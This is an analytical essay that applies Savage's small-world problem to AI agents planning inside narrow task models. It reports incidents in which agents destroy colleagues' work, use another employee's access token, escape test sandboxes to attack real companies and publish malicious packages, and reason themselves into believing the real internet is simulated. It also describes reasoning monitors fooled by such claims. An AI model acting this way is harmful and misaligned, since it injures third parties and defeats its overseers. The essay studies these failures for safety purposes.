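# Savage's Small-World Problem for AI Agents That Plan Inside Task Models

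## Savage's small worlds and the question they raise for AI agents

The small-world problem is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the results of a choice are uncertain. The American statistician Leonard Savage raised it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory of rational choice applies, in its ideal form, to a single decision that covers everything a person might ever care about. Nobody can write that decision down, so people solve small, manageable parts of it instead. The best act in the small problem may not be the best act in the world as a whole, and Savage could give no general rule for choosing small problems in which it would be. AI agents that plan a task with a model of that task alone face much the same problem, because their actions also affect things that the model leaves out.

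### The omelet and expected utility

Savage describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. Exactly one state is true, and the person deciding does not know which. A consequence is "anything that may happen to the person", which includes money, health and the well-being of others. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. If two acts have the same consequence in every state, Savage treats them as the same act.

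Savage's example is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, unbroken egg that will go to waste if it isn't used. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten. The table lists the six consequences, each followed in brackets by its utility, a number for how much the cook values it. The numbers are only illustrative, since Savage gives none here.

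| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its consequences, weighted by their probabilities. For an act f, this is Σ P(s)·U(f(s)), where the sum runs over the states s. If the cook thinks the egg has a one in twenty chance of being rotten, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, compared with 8.9 for using the saucer and 7.05 for throwing the egg away. At a one in five chance, the expected utilities are 8, 8.6 and 7.2, so the saucer is best. The saucer becomes better than the bowl when the chance exceeds one in eight.

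Savage's main result is a representation theorem. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, she chooses as though she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every consequence, and preferred the act with the higher expected utility. Her preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) stresses that the postulates require only that her decisions be consistent with one another, so her probabilities may be inaccurate.

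### Two proverbs and a lifelong decision

The omelet table looks incomplete. The cook may not know, for instance, whether one rotten egg really spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage handles this by adding states. The egg's two conditions and the two possible answers to the culinary question make four. The cook may also face a new decision about breakfast if the omelet fails. Savage handles this by splitting "break into bowl" into several acts, one of which includes making toast if the omelet fails and another taking the family to a restaurant. The cook then chooses one policy at the start instead of making a chain of decisions.

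The trouble is that this procedure has no obvious stopping place short of the person's whole life. Savage accepts as much. In the extreme idealisation that guides his book, a person has only one decision to make, namely how to live, and makes it once and for all. He associates this outlook with the proverb "Look before you leap" and sets against it another, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to its limit, the first proverb would have a person compare every possible policy for the rest of his life, in full detail, against every state the world might be in. He calls that "utterly ridiculous", on the ground that the task is nowhere near human powers. Nobody can even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. (How much more he conceded in this passage is a matter of dispute.)

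Savage nevertheless keeps "look before you leap" as the subject of his theory and makes room within it for "cross that bridge when you come to it". He takes the second proverb to mean artificially confining attention to a world small enough that one can look before leaping there. Such a small world is a simplified decision problem, with coarser states and consequences than those of the grand world, which is the idealised complete description of everything that could matter to the person deciding.

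States in a small world are coarser in that each one can cover many states of a larger world. Suppose a carton holds a dozen eggs, one of them brown, and a person cares only about whether the brown one is rotten. "The brown egg is rotten" then completely describes a state of her small world. In the world of the whole carton, the same sentence covers 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs. Her small world leaves all of those states possible but does not distinguish between them. Savage thinks that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. But the largest candidate, the entire history of the universe, is too vague to use, and modest worlds are much simpler to handle.

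Savage admits that he cannot formulate criteria for choosing a small world, and he doubts that complete and sharp ones exist. He leaves the choice to judgment and experience, and takes some comfort from the fact that people have a lot of practice at it and largely agree. Later in the book he derives a formal test for whether a small world has the right probabilities, but he finds no satisfactory way to apply it.

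According to Binmore, size matters so much because a person has to build consistent probabilities from gut feelings. She asks what she would believe after each piece of news that might reach her, notices that the answers clash, and revises them until they fit. She can finish only if she can list the possible news beforehand. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) draw a similar contrast in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, where they use the name "Savage's problem" for the dangers of carrying small-world methods into large worlds. A manufacturer can use geometry to find the soup can that holds twelve ounces with the least tin, and can safely claim that no other design uses less. The designer of an aircraft's flight control system cannot safely claim to have found the best design, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

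### Jones's car

Defining a small world means choosing which consequences to distinguish as well as which states. Savage illustrates this with a second example. Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money and go without a car. On the simplest analysis, he is comparing three sure enjoyments, so probability plays no role.

Yet none of the three is sure. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, which is worth putting up with only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm and scenic place. He would regret buying either car if illness in the family soon left him short of money. But if prices are about to rise steeply, almost any durable purchase is better than holding cash. "The convertible" could therefore lead to many possible futures, depending on holidays, illness and inflation. In the grand world it is an act with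 uncertain results, and Savage defines a small-world consequence as a grand-world act. He suspects that a truly sure consequence is an idealisation that nothing real may come close to.

Jones can still use his table of three entries if the value he puts on each entry is the right average over all the more detailed outcomes it covers. People plausibly do roughly this. Jones's liking for the convertible already reflects his hopes for the holiday, even if he never spells them out. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) describes Savage's position as a retreat to an ideal in which every consideration that is not explicit is implicit, so making it explicit cannot change the choice. The paper rejects this ideal and accepts that taking more into account can change which act a person picks. If that is true of people, the problem is more serious for a machine whose preferences over outcomes come from a written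 goal or a training signal, because nothing ensures that the value assigned to the car reflects the holiday.

### The task model of a coding agent

Savage's problem matters for AI because the field adopted his theory. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes subjective expected utility (expected utility with personal probabilities, as in the omelet) as the de facto theory of rationality in artificial intelligence and in reinforcement learning, the branch in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Laskey and Lehner (1994) pointed out in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds* that practical reasoning of this kind requires local models built for a particular problem, so AI took on the need for small worlds along with the theory. *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013), which is about agents with limited computing power, raises the question of what justifies using decision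 theory on a small world if the formal case for it assumes coherence across the grand world.

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. A programmer might tell one to make a program pass a set of automatic checks, called a test suite, on a machine that other people are also using. To plan, the agent needs a task model, which is a representation of what might be wrong with the program, what the agent can do and what would result. This model may exist only implicitly in what the agent has learned. The wider world is everything the agent's actions can affect, whether or not the task model represents it. In this example, it includes other users' files and running jobs, the computing bill, and whatever people later do with the program.

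Suppose the tests fail because of a database fault. The agent can restart the database that everyone on the machine shares, which gives the tests a 0.95 probability of passing, or set up a private copy, which gives them a 0.90 probability. The task utility, which is an outcome's value under the goal as described in the task model's terms, is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The restart is then locally optimal, meaning it has the highest expected utility in the task model. Now suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the restart would destroy a colleague's long-running job, and that this loss should count for 0.5 on the same scale. Counting this loss, the restart's expected value is 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the private copy, still at 0.90, is the better act.

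When is a locally optimal act a also best once all its effects count? An act can have a harmful side effect and still be best. If the chance of a running job were 0.05 instead of 0.4, the restart would be worth 0.925 and would still be the best act, even counting the harm. With these numbers, the restart stops being best only when the chance exceeds 0.1. A harmless act may not be best either, because the task model may leave out a larger benefit that a different act would bring.

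The coding agent is worse placed than Jones in one respect. Jones's small-world and grand-world utilities are both his own. The agent's task utility comes from training or from a goal that someone else specified, while the losses fall on people whose values the goal may not include. "Best once all its effects count" therefore has to mean best by a standard other than the agent's own goal, such as the considered judgment of the people it works for and affects.

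### Three reasons for outside harm

An agent that restarts the shared database and destroys a colleague's work may have done so because its task model leaves out other users' jobs. The loss is then an omitted effect. It is an unvalued effect if the model includes the job, with the correct 0.4 chance that it is present, but the goal gives its destruction no weight. In both cases the agent computes 0.95 for the restart and 0.90 for the copy, so it restarts the database. The agent may also represent the loss and give it some weight, but restart anyway because the gain is larger. With a weight of 0.1, the restart comes to 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.91, which is still higher than 0.90 for the copy.

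Strictly, only omission is a small-world failure of the model. An unvalued effect is a failure of the goal, and a larger or more accurate model will not fix it, because the agent will predict the damage more precisely and still cause it. Savage's theory has little need to separate the two, because his consequences include anything the person could be concerned about, and an effect she does not care about is no loss by her own standard. When an agent knowingly causes a harm that it gives weight to, there may be no failure, since people often inconvenience each other slightly for good reasons. If there is a fault, it lies in the weight (0.1 where 0.5 was right) or in the odds, for example if the agent wrongly estimates the chance that a job is running at one in a hundred.

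Telling the agent about the colleague's job therefore helps only if the goal already gives some weight to such things. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a similar case at the AI company Anthropic. A researcher asked an earlier version of that model to end one particular evaluation on a server. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model did it in a way that took down all similar evaluations by all users. Given the warnings, ignorance alone probably does not explain what the model did, although it may not have taken them into account when planning.

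The evidence is more direct for a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal activity indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. In one automated test, the model had to submit a code change and found that security rules blocked the usual tool. It found another employee's access token, noted in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it. If the reasoning text is reliable, the model's representation of the situation included the effect before it acted. The model may have given the effect no weight, or given it some weight and still judged the task more important, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour alone.

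Other cases are harder to classify. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an incident inside OpenAI in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The coding agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running there and force-deleted workspaces that possibly contained unsaved work. Perhaps the agent's plan left that work out. But eWeek also notes OpenAI's warning that the model could assume an action is permitted unless someone has explicitly prohibited it. An agent with that habit treats changes to anything nobody mentions as harmless, which is closer to a fault in the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in agentic coding the new models go beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the absolute rates remain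 low.

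## How a learned agent's task model gets its boundary, and what happens when the boundary is wrong

Savage left the choice of a small world to the decision-maker's judgment. With a learned agent, the people who train it make part of that choice, and whoever writes its instructions makes another part, often without noticing. The agent decides the rest as it works.

### What fixes the boundary

Some agents learn a simulator of their surroundings and plan by trying out actions in it. An engineer first decides what counts as a state of the training environment, which actions the agent can take and what earns reward. The agent then acts in that environment, records what happens, and uses the records to estimate P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. To plan, it runs candidate sequences of actions through this estimate and picks the one with the highest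 predicted reward.

The engineer sets much of the boundary by defining the states. If the states don't record whether anyone else is using a machine, the simulator won't include other users, however much experience the agent gets. A feature that the states do record can still be missing from the simulator if it never varies in training. A warehouse robot that has only worked in an empty building may have a sensor that detects people but no model of how they move.

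Training can also add something to the task model that doesn't belong there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from February, when Claude Mythos Preview was still in training. The company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Some of its other training tasks did have one. Anthropic threw away three days of training and changed the environments.

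A language-model agent's boundary forms partly during the task. The agent starts with what it learned in training and a prompt that describes the task. Each file it opens and each command it runs then adds text to its context, the text it works from at every step. A fact that is neither in the context nor in what the model has learned cannot affect its next action. The coding agent from the previous section will find out about a colleague's running job only if the prompt mentions it or the agent happens to list what is running. Its early steps therefore affect what its later plans can take into account. On a long task, the boundary can shift again when the context fills up and software replaces the older parts with a summary.

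An agent can also build a model for a single question and discard it afterwards, in which case it has to choose the variables before it can calculate anything. A sensible rule is to include a variable if doing so improves the plan by more than it costs. In the database example, an agent that leaves out the colleague's job ends up with the restart, at 0.75, instead of the private copy, at 0.90. Including the job is therefore worth 0.15. (If the agent can check whether a job is running, it does a little better, at 0.93, because it can restart the database whenever the machine is free.)

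The rule is hard to follow because calculating the 0.15 already requires the larger model's probabilities and losses. In practice the agent has to guess which variables will matter. A worse problem arises when the agent measures improvement by its task utility, which counts only whether the tests pass. The restart then scores best whether or not the model includes the job, so including the job gains nothing and isn't worth any extra resources. An agent that picks variables for their usefulness to the task will tend to drop the ones that matter only to other people. A fault in the goal can thus cause a fault in the model, because the agent has no reason to represent effects to which its goal assigns no value.

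### Greco's two stages and Dennett's robot

In *Humility and Complexity*, the philosopher Daniel Greco (2025) divides decision-making into two stages. The agent first constructs a small world by settling which questions to consider, then analyses that small world, where it can use ordinary expected utility. Greco is replying to Gilbert Harman, who held that people cannot make much use of probabilities because keeping a large body of them up to date is far too complicated. Greco argues that yes-or-no beliefs have the same problem. Chess, Savage's example, involves no chance but is still too large to plan in full. Everyone therefore needs to cut the problem down, and once it is small enough, probabilities are manageable too, at least approximately.

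Greco quotes a parable by Daniel Dennett to show what the first stage has to achieve. A robot named R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but had not inferred that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. The bomb goes off after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, while it is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, has a method for marking implications as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 is still outside the room, listing the thousands of irrelevant implications it must ignore.

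R1's failure is the closest to the coding agent's. An agent can have every fact it needs to predict an effect and still leave that effect out of its plan. For example, the colleague's job may be on a list of running processes in the agent's context, while the agent reasons as if the machine were free. The two later robots show why checking everything doesn't solve the problem.

Greco adds that whatever the first stage leaves out has probability zero in the second. A poker player who considers only hands from the standard 52 cards gives no weight to a card from some other kind of deck. The second stage therefore cannot reveal a mistake made in the first. However precisely R1 computed the expected utility of pulling the wagon, the calculation would not have included the bomb. Any warning has to come from an observation that is hard to explain within the small world. The agent can then rebuild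 its model or explain the observation away. Greco thinks open-mindedness consists largely in the willingness to rebuild, but he admits that nobody yet has an adequate account of how agents construct small worlds or when they should revise them.

### What competent agents must have learned

Training might solve the problem without anyone understanding how. An agent that succeeds at enough different tasks might have to learn how its environment works, including the parts it could ignore if it had only one task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*.

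Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and the error is at most

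|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method estimates how often action a in state s leads to s′ by offering the agent bets. Each bet is a goal with two branches. The agent's first action commits it to either "at most k of the next 100 tries will lead to s′" or "more than k will", and it then carries out the tries. If the true probability is 0.7, a competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It switches when k is near 70, and dividing that k by 100 gives the estimate.

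For this transition, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 101 reveals the probability to within about 0.07, and at depth 1,001 the margin is about 0.02. For rare events, which include many of the accidents people worry about, the margin can be larger than the probability. If the probability is one in a thousand, the margin at depth 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited goals need not learn such transitions.

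The theorem also depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. They tested the longer-horizon result on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

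Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test tasks, and allows agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. However, its bound for fully visible environments includes a term proportional to the agent's average shortfall, and longer goals do not remove that term. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. For agents that choose at random, it requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent with a rate of one half could toss a coin on every bet and reveal nothing.

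None of this shows that an agent consults its world model when it plans a particular task. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, but they explicitly make no claim about whether the agent uses it for planning. Their estimate of the model comes from comparing the agent's choices across many goals, whereas a task gives the agent only one goal. R1 would illustrate this if it could win bets about what rides on wagons and still leave the bomb out of its plan.

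The theorems also take the list of states as given. If that list does not distinguish a machine running a colleague's job from one that isn't, an agent can satisfy every condition and know nothing about the job. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. Cifuentes notes that his result holds even when all states look the same to the agent, but only because the goals refer to the real states. When goals refer only to what the agent observes, such as "the test report shows no failures", an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

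The theorems give some support to the idea that more capable agents will outgrow the weakness of planning inside a narrow task model, since success at longer and more varied tasks requires a more accurate model of whatever those tasks depend on. But *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that the weakness will never disappear. Researchers usually treat an agent and its environment as separate, so a large enough agent could in principle hold a complete model of the environment. Lewandowski and colleagues put the agent inside the environment, as a finite program running on part of a larger computation. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its neighbours. The environment always has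 more capacity than the agent inside it, however large the agent grows.

This proves that every agent must leave something out, but not that the omissions will be important. A larger agent may well have room for every file and running job on a shared machine. I expect many particular omissions to disappear as agents improve, though never all of them. But the tendency to drop whatever has no value under the goal has little to do with capacity. Even an agent with room to spare has no reason, under its task utility, to put effort into finding out about the colleague's job.

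### Closed tests that were open

Several incidents in 2026 show what can happen when an agent's picture of its surroundings is wrong. AI companies test how well their models can hack with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

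Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. By then it had scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

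The four incidents had the same origin. Anthropic's prompt told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. A model that accepted this prompt would have no real third parties in its task model, and anything it reached would seem to be part of the exercise.

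Claude Mythos 5 appears to have reasoned in this way. Its task was to break into a fictional company, and it decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It noted that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging, perhaps because its training data made that year look like the future. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them exposed a security company's login details, which the model used to get into that company's database. When automated scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

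An internal research model of about the same capability made a similar mistake. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. After failing to reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The model seems to have rebuilt its small world, as Greco recommends. But when Anthropic restarted it from points in the recorded run, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck.

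Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, was given an exercise in which the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, the model could not reach the fictional target, found the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but did not stop for that reason in any of them.

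According to Anthropic, the model assumed that the real company was a permitted target because the company was reachable and its name matched. This was also a boundary error, but of a different kind. The task model included the company but left out whether attacking it was permitted. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. So permission evidently carried some weight in its goal, and better information could have prevented at least part of the harm.

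The remaining cases are harder to place. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, and Anthropic has not yet studied that case in the same depth. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken several unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a false claim of isolation cannot explain those actions. OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier to reach anyone outside. They almost certainly represented the barrier, but they may have taken it for part of the test, because the exercise was about breaking into systems.

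### Did Mythos 5 make an honest mistake?

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because, it said, the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic has since revised this view and now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

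The best evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet but rarely did so while working on the task. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. The world-model theorems allow for this gap between what an agent can predict and what it uses.

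The researchers paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it answered yes up to 88% of the time. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. Later the software condensed the model's context into a summary, and the figure rose back to about 40%. Nothing outside the context had changed in a way that would explain the rise, so the accumulated text had probably caused much of the earlier decline.

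Bias in reading the evidence explains only part of this behavior. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the target was simulated, stronger evidence that the target was real should have held it back. Researchers tested this by restarting the model just before it committed to the plan, with edited evidence in its context. When the evidence suggested that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at around 45%. Certainty did change what the model did. When an added line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

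This is a strange pattern for an agent that weighs possible harm by its probability. Suppose that the flag is worth G, that attacking a real system does harm L, and that stopping is worth nothing. If there is a 10% chance that the system is real, continuing is best only if G is greater than 0.1 × L, so the harm must be less than ten times the value of the flag. When asked, Mythos 5 sometimes put the chance at about 10%. When the researchers then asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to claiming that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that no operator would read its answer.

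I think the most likely explanation is that the task influenced which small world the model stayed in. Accepting that the internet was real would have meant giving up the plan, and the model kept finding reasons not to accept it. Anthropic found no sign that the model was knowingly dishonest, and its analyses of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence of a mismatch between that activity and what the model wrote. The experiments are limited because edited records cannot perfectly reproduce the original test and other language models graded most of the answers.

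If this is right, correcting a false statement in the prompt will help but won't be enough. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is sound advice on small-world grounds, because the instruction applies whether or not there is a connection, whereas the claim and any reasoning based on it fail as soon as a web page loads. But an instruction can become less effective. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to keep to the systems named in its task, it stopped at once 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came after the reminder.

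An agent's mistaken boundary can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would not have flagged the Mythos 5 run, because they accepted the model's written claim that its environment was a simulation and so classed its actions as harmless. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

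In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic suspects that changes in training are responsible. Greater capability is unlikely to be the main reason for such differences, because Mythos 5 and the equally capable research model responded very differently to evidence that their targets were real. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test cannot show what they would do if they mistook a real company for a simulated one.

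## When a small world has the right probabilities and values

An agent can choose the wrong act even when its task model contains every relevant state and all its probabilities are accurate. Savage explains why in section 5.5 of his book, where he constructs a small world from the grand world and asks when the two agree.

### Cutting the small world out

Savage discusses the grand world "tongue in cheek", as a device for judging smaller problems. He supposes that the person already has a probability P for every grand-world event, and that each grand-world consequence is a number that measures its utility. A grand-world act f therefore yields a number f(s) in each state s, and she prefers the act with the higher expected value E(f).

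To build a small world from a grand world, one first divides the grand-world states into non-overlapping cells that together include every state. Each cell is a small-world state, and any collection of cells is a small-world event. One then lists a finite number of small-world consequences, each of which is a grand-world act.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a fault in an online shop's checkout page by tomorrow. The agent's small world might describe tomorrow only by how busy the shop will be. Let x be the fraction of days that are busier than tomorrow, so that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and call tomorrow busy if x is below one half. The small world's consequences might be "repaired" and "not repaired". Like Jones's convertible, "repaired" is not a sure outcome, because its value depends on how many customers come and what they want to buy.

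A small-world act assigns one of the listed consequences to each cell. To find what the act yields in a grand-world state s, we look up the cell that contains s, then the consequence the act assigns to that cell, and finally what that consequence is worth in s. Every small-world act therefore corresponds to exactly one grand-world act. Savage stipulates that the person ranks small-world acts in the same order as the corresponding grand-world acts, so her small-world ranking is correct by definition. The probabilities and utilities that fit this ranking may still differ from the ones she has in the grand world.

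Savage's example is a lottery in which a player may win a car, win a goat, face a firing squad or stay as he was. He admits that a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases. As a first approximation, he lets the best of those purchases stand for the whole set.

### The postulates that can fail

Savage asks, for each of his seven postulates, whether a small world automatically satisfies it if the grand world satisfies all seven.

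| Postulate | What it requires | In a small world |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The person can rank all acts, with ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive. | Automatic |
| P2 | If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, her preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are. | Automatic |
| P3 | Learning that an event has occurred does not change her ranking of any two consequences, unless the event makes her indifferent between all acts. | Can fail |
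| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | Can fail |
| P5 | She is not indifferent between all consequences. | Can fail |
| P6 | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's consequence on one of them would not undo the preference. | Can fail |
| P7 | If she prefers an act to none of the consequences that a second act might have, she does not prefer it to the second act. | Automatic, because the list of consequences is finite |

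P5 fails only if all the listed consequences have the same expected value. P6 fails for any small world with a finite number of states, such as the omelet table, because "good" and "rotten" do not divide into ever less likely events. One remedy is to add an endless series of coin tosses to each state's description. "The egg is rotten" then splits into as many unlikely cases as P6 requires.

P3 raises a more serious difficulty. Savage imagines someone going on a picnic who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the bathing suit but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. This seems to violate P3. Savage answers that owning a bathing suit is an act, and that the consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Learning where the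 picnic will be does not change how she ranks those experiences.

This answer describes consequences more fully, which moves the problem towards the grand world. A small world leaves out detail, and if it lists "bathing suit" and "racket" as consequences, it violates P3. The person can then satisfy P3 only by changing the list.

P4 can fail even where P3 holds. Suppose that busy and quiet days are equally likely, that a finished repair is worth 1.6 on a busy day and 0.4 on a quiet day, and that a discount on the shop's hosting bill is worth 0.3 on either. If the prize is a repair, someone would rather bet on a busy day, because that bet is worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and a bet on a quiet day is worth 0.2. If the prize is the discount, both bets are worth 0.15 and she is indifferent. No single probability of a busy day can explain both attitudes, so P4 fails. P3 still holds, because a repair is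 better than a discount on both kinds of day. Without the discount, a repair would be the only possible prize and P4 would hold automatically, as it does in any small world with only two consequences.

Savage uses the term pseudo-microcosm for a small world that satisfies all seven of his postulates. His representation theorem then applies, so some probability and some utility fit the person's small-world choices. The small world is a microcosm if this probability agrees with the grand-world probability P for every small-world event and each consequence's utility equals its expected utility in the grand world. Savage thinks one can turn any small world into a pseudo-microcosm by enlarging it somewhat, without overwhelming difficulty. He finds it much harder to tell whether the result is a microcosm.

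### Where the small world's probability comes from

Suppose the small world is a pseudo-microcosm, and take two of its consequences, g and h, with h the better one on average. A bet on an event B is an act that yields h if B occurs and g if it does not. This amounts to having g in every state plus the difference h − g in the states where B occurs. The bet's expected value is therefore

E(g) + E(h − g | B) · P(B),

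where E(h − g | B) is the expected difference between the two consequences given that B occurs. The person would rather bet on B than on some other event if the second term is larger for B. Dividing that term by E(h − g), which is the same for every event, gives

Q(B) = E(h − g | B) · P(B) / E(h − g).

Q(B) is the share of the total expected gain from having h instead of g that falls within B. Q is a probability because it equals 1 for the event containing all states, its values for events that don't overlap add up, and P3 ensures that it is never negative. Q also ranks events in the same order as the person's bets. Only one probability can do that in a world that satisfies Savage's postulates, so Q is the small world's probability, and any other pair of consequences with unequal values would give the same Q.

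The utilities turn out to need no correction. Consider an act that yields the consequence k on the event Bₖ, for each k on the list. Its expected value is E(g) plus the sum of the terms E(k − g | Bₖ) · P(Bₖ). By the formula for Q, each of these terms equals E(k − g) · Q(Bₖ). Since the values Q(Bₖ) add up to 1, the total is

Σ E(k) · Q(Bₖ).

This is an expected utility in which each consequence's utility is its average value over the whole grand world. Savage found this somewhat surprising. Average values always work as utilities in a pseudo-microcosm when combined with Q, so only the probabilities can differ from the grand world's.

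Comparing Q(B) with P(B) shows when they agree. They are equal for every event if and only if

E(h − g | B) = E(h − g)

for every small-world event B with a positive probability. The expected difference between two consequences must be the same whichever small-world event occurs. The consequences themselves may vary. If quiet days are bad for the shop, but equally bad with and without a working checkout page, the difference between "repaired" and "not repaired" stays the same and the condition holds. Savage adds that if a small world is already a pseudo-microcosm, it is enough to check the condition for one pair of consequences with unequal expected values.

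### The unit square and the lottery drum

Savage gives an example in which every postulate holds but the condition fails. The grand world is a unit square. Each point (x, y) is a state, and the probability of a region is its area. The small world records only x, so each of its states is a vertical line. Its consequences are zero and finitely many positive multiples of one function h(x, y), which is positive everywhere.

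This is a pseudo-microcosm. P3 holds because a larger multiple of h is better than a smaller one at every point, whatever the person learns about x. P4 holds because all the prizes vary in proportion to each other, so changing the prize cannot change which event is the better bet. P5 holds because h is better than zero, and P6 holds because one can cut the square into vertical strips as thin as one likes.

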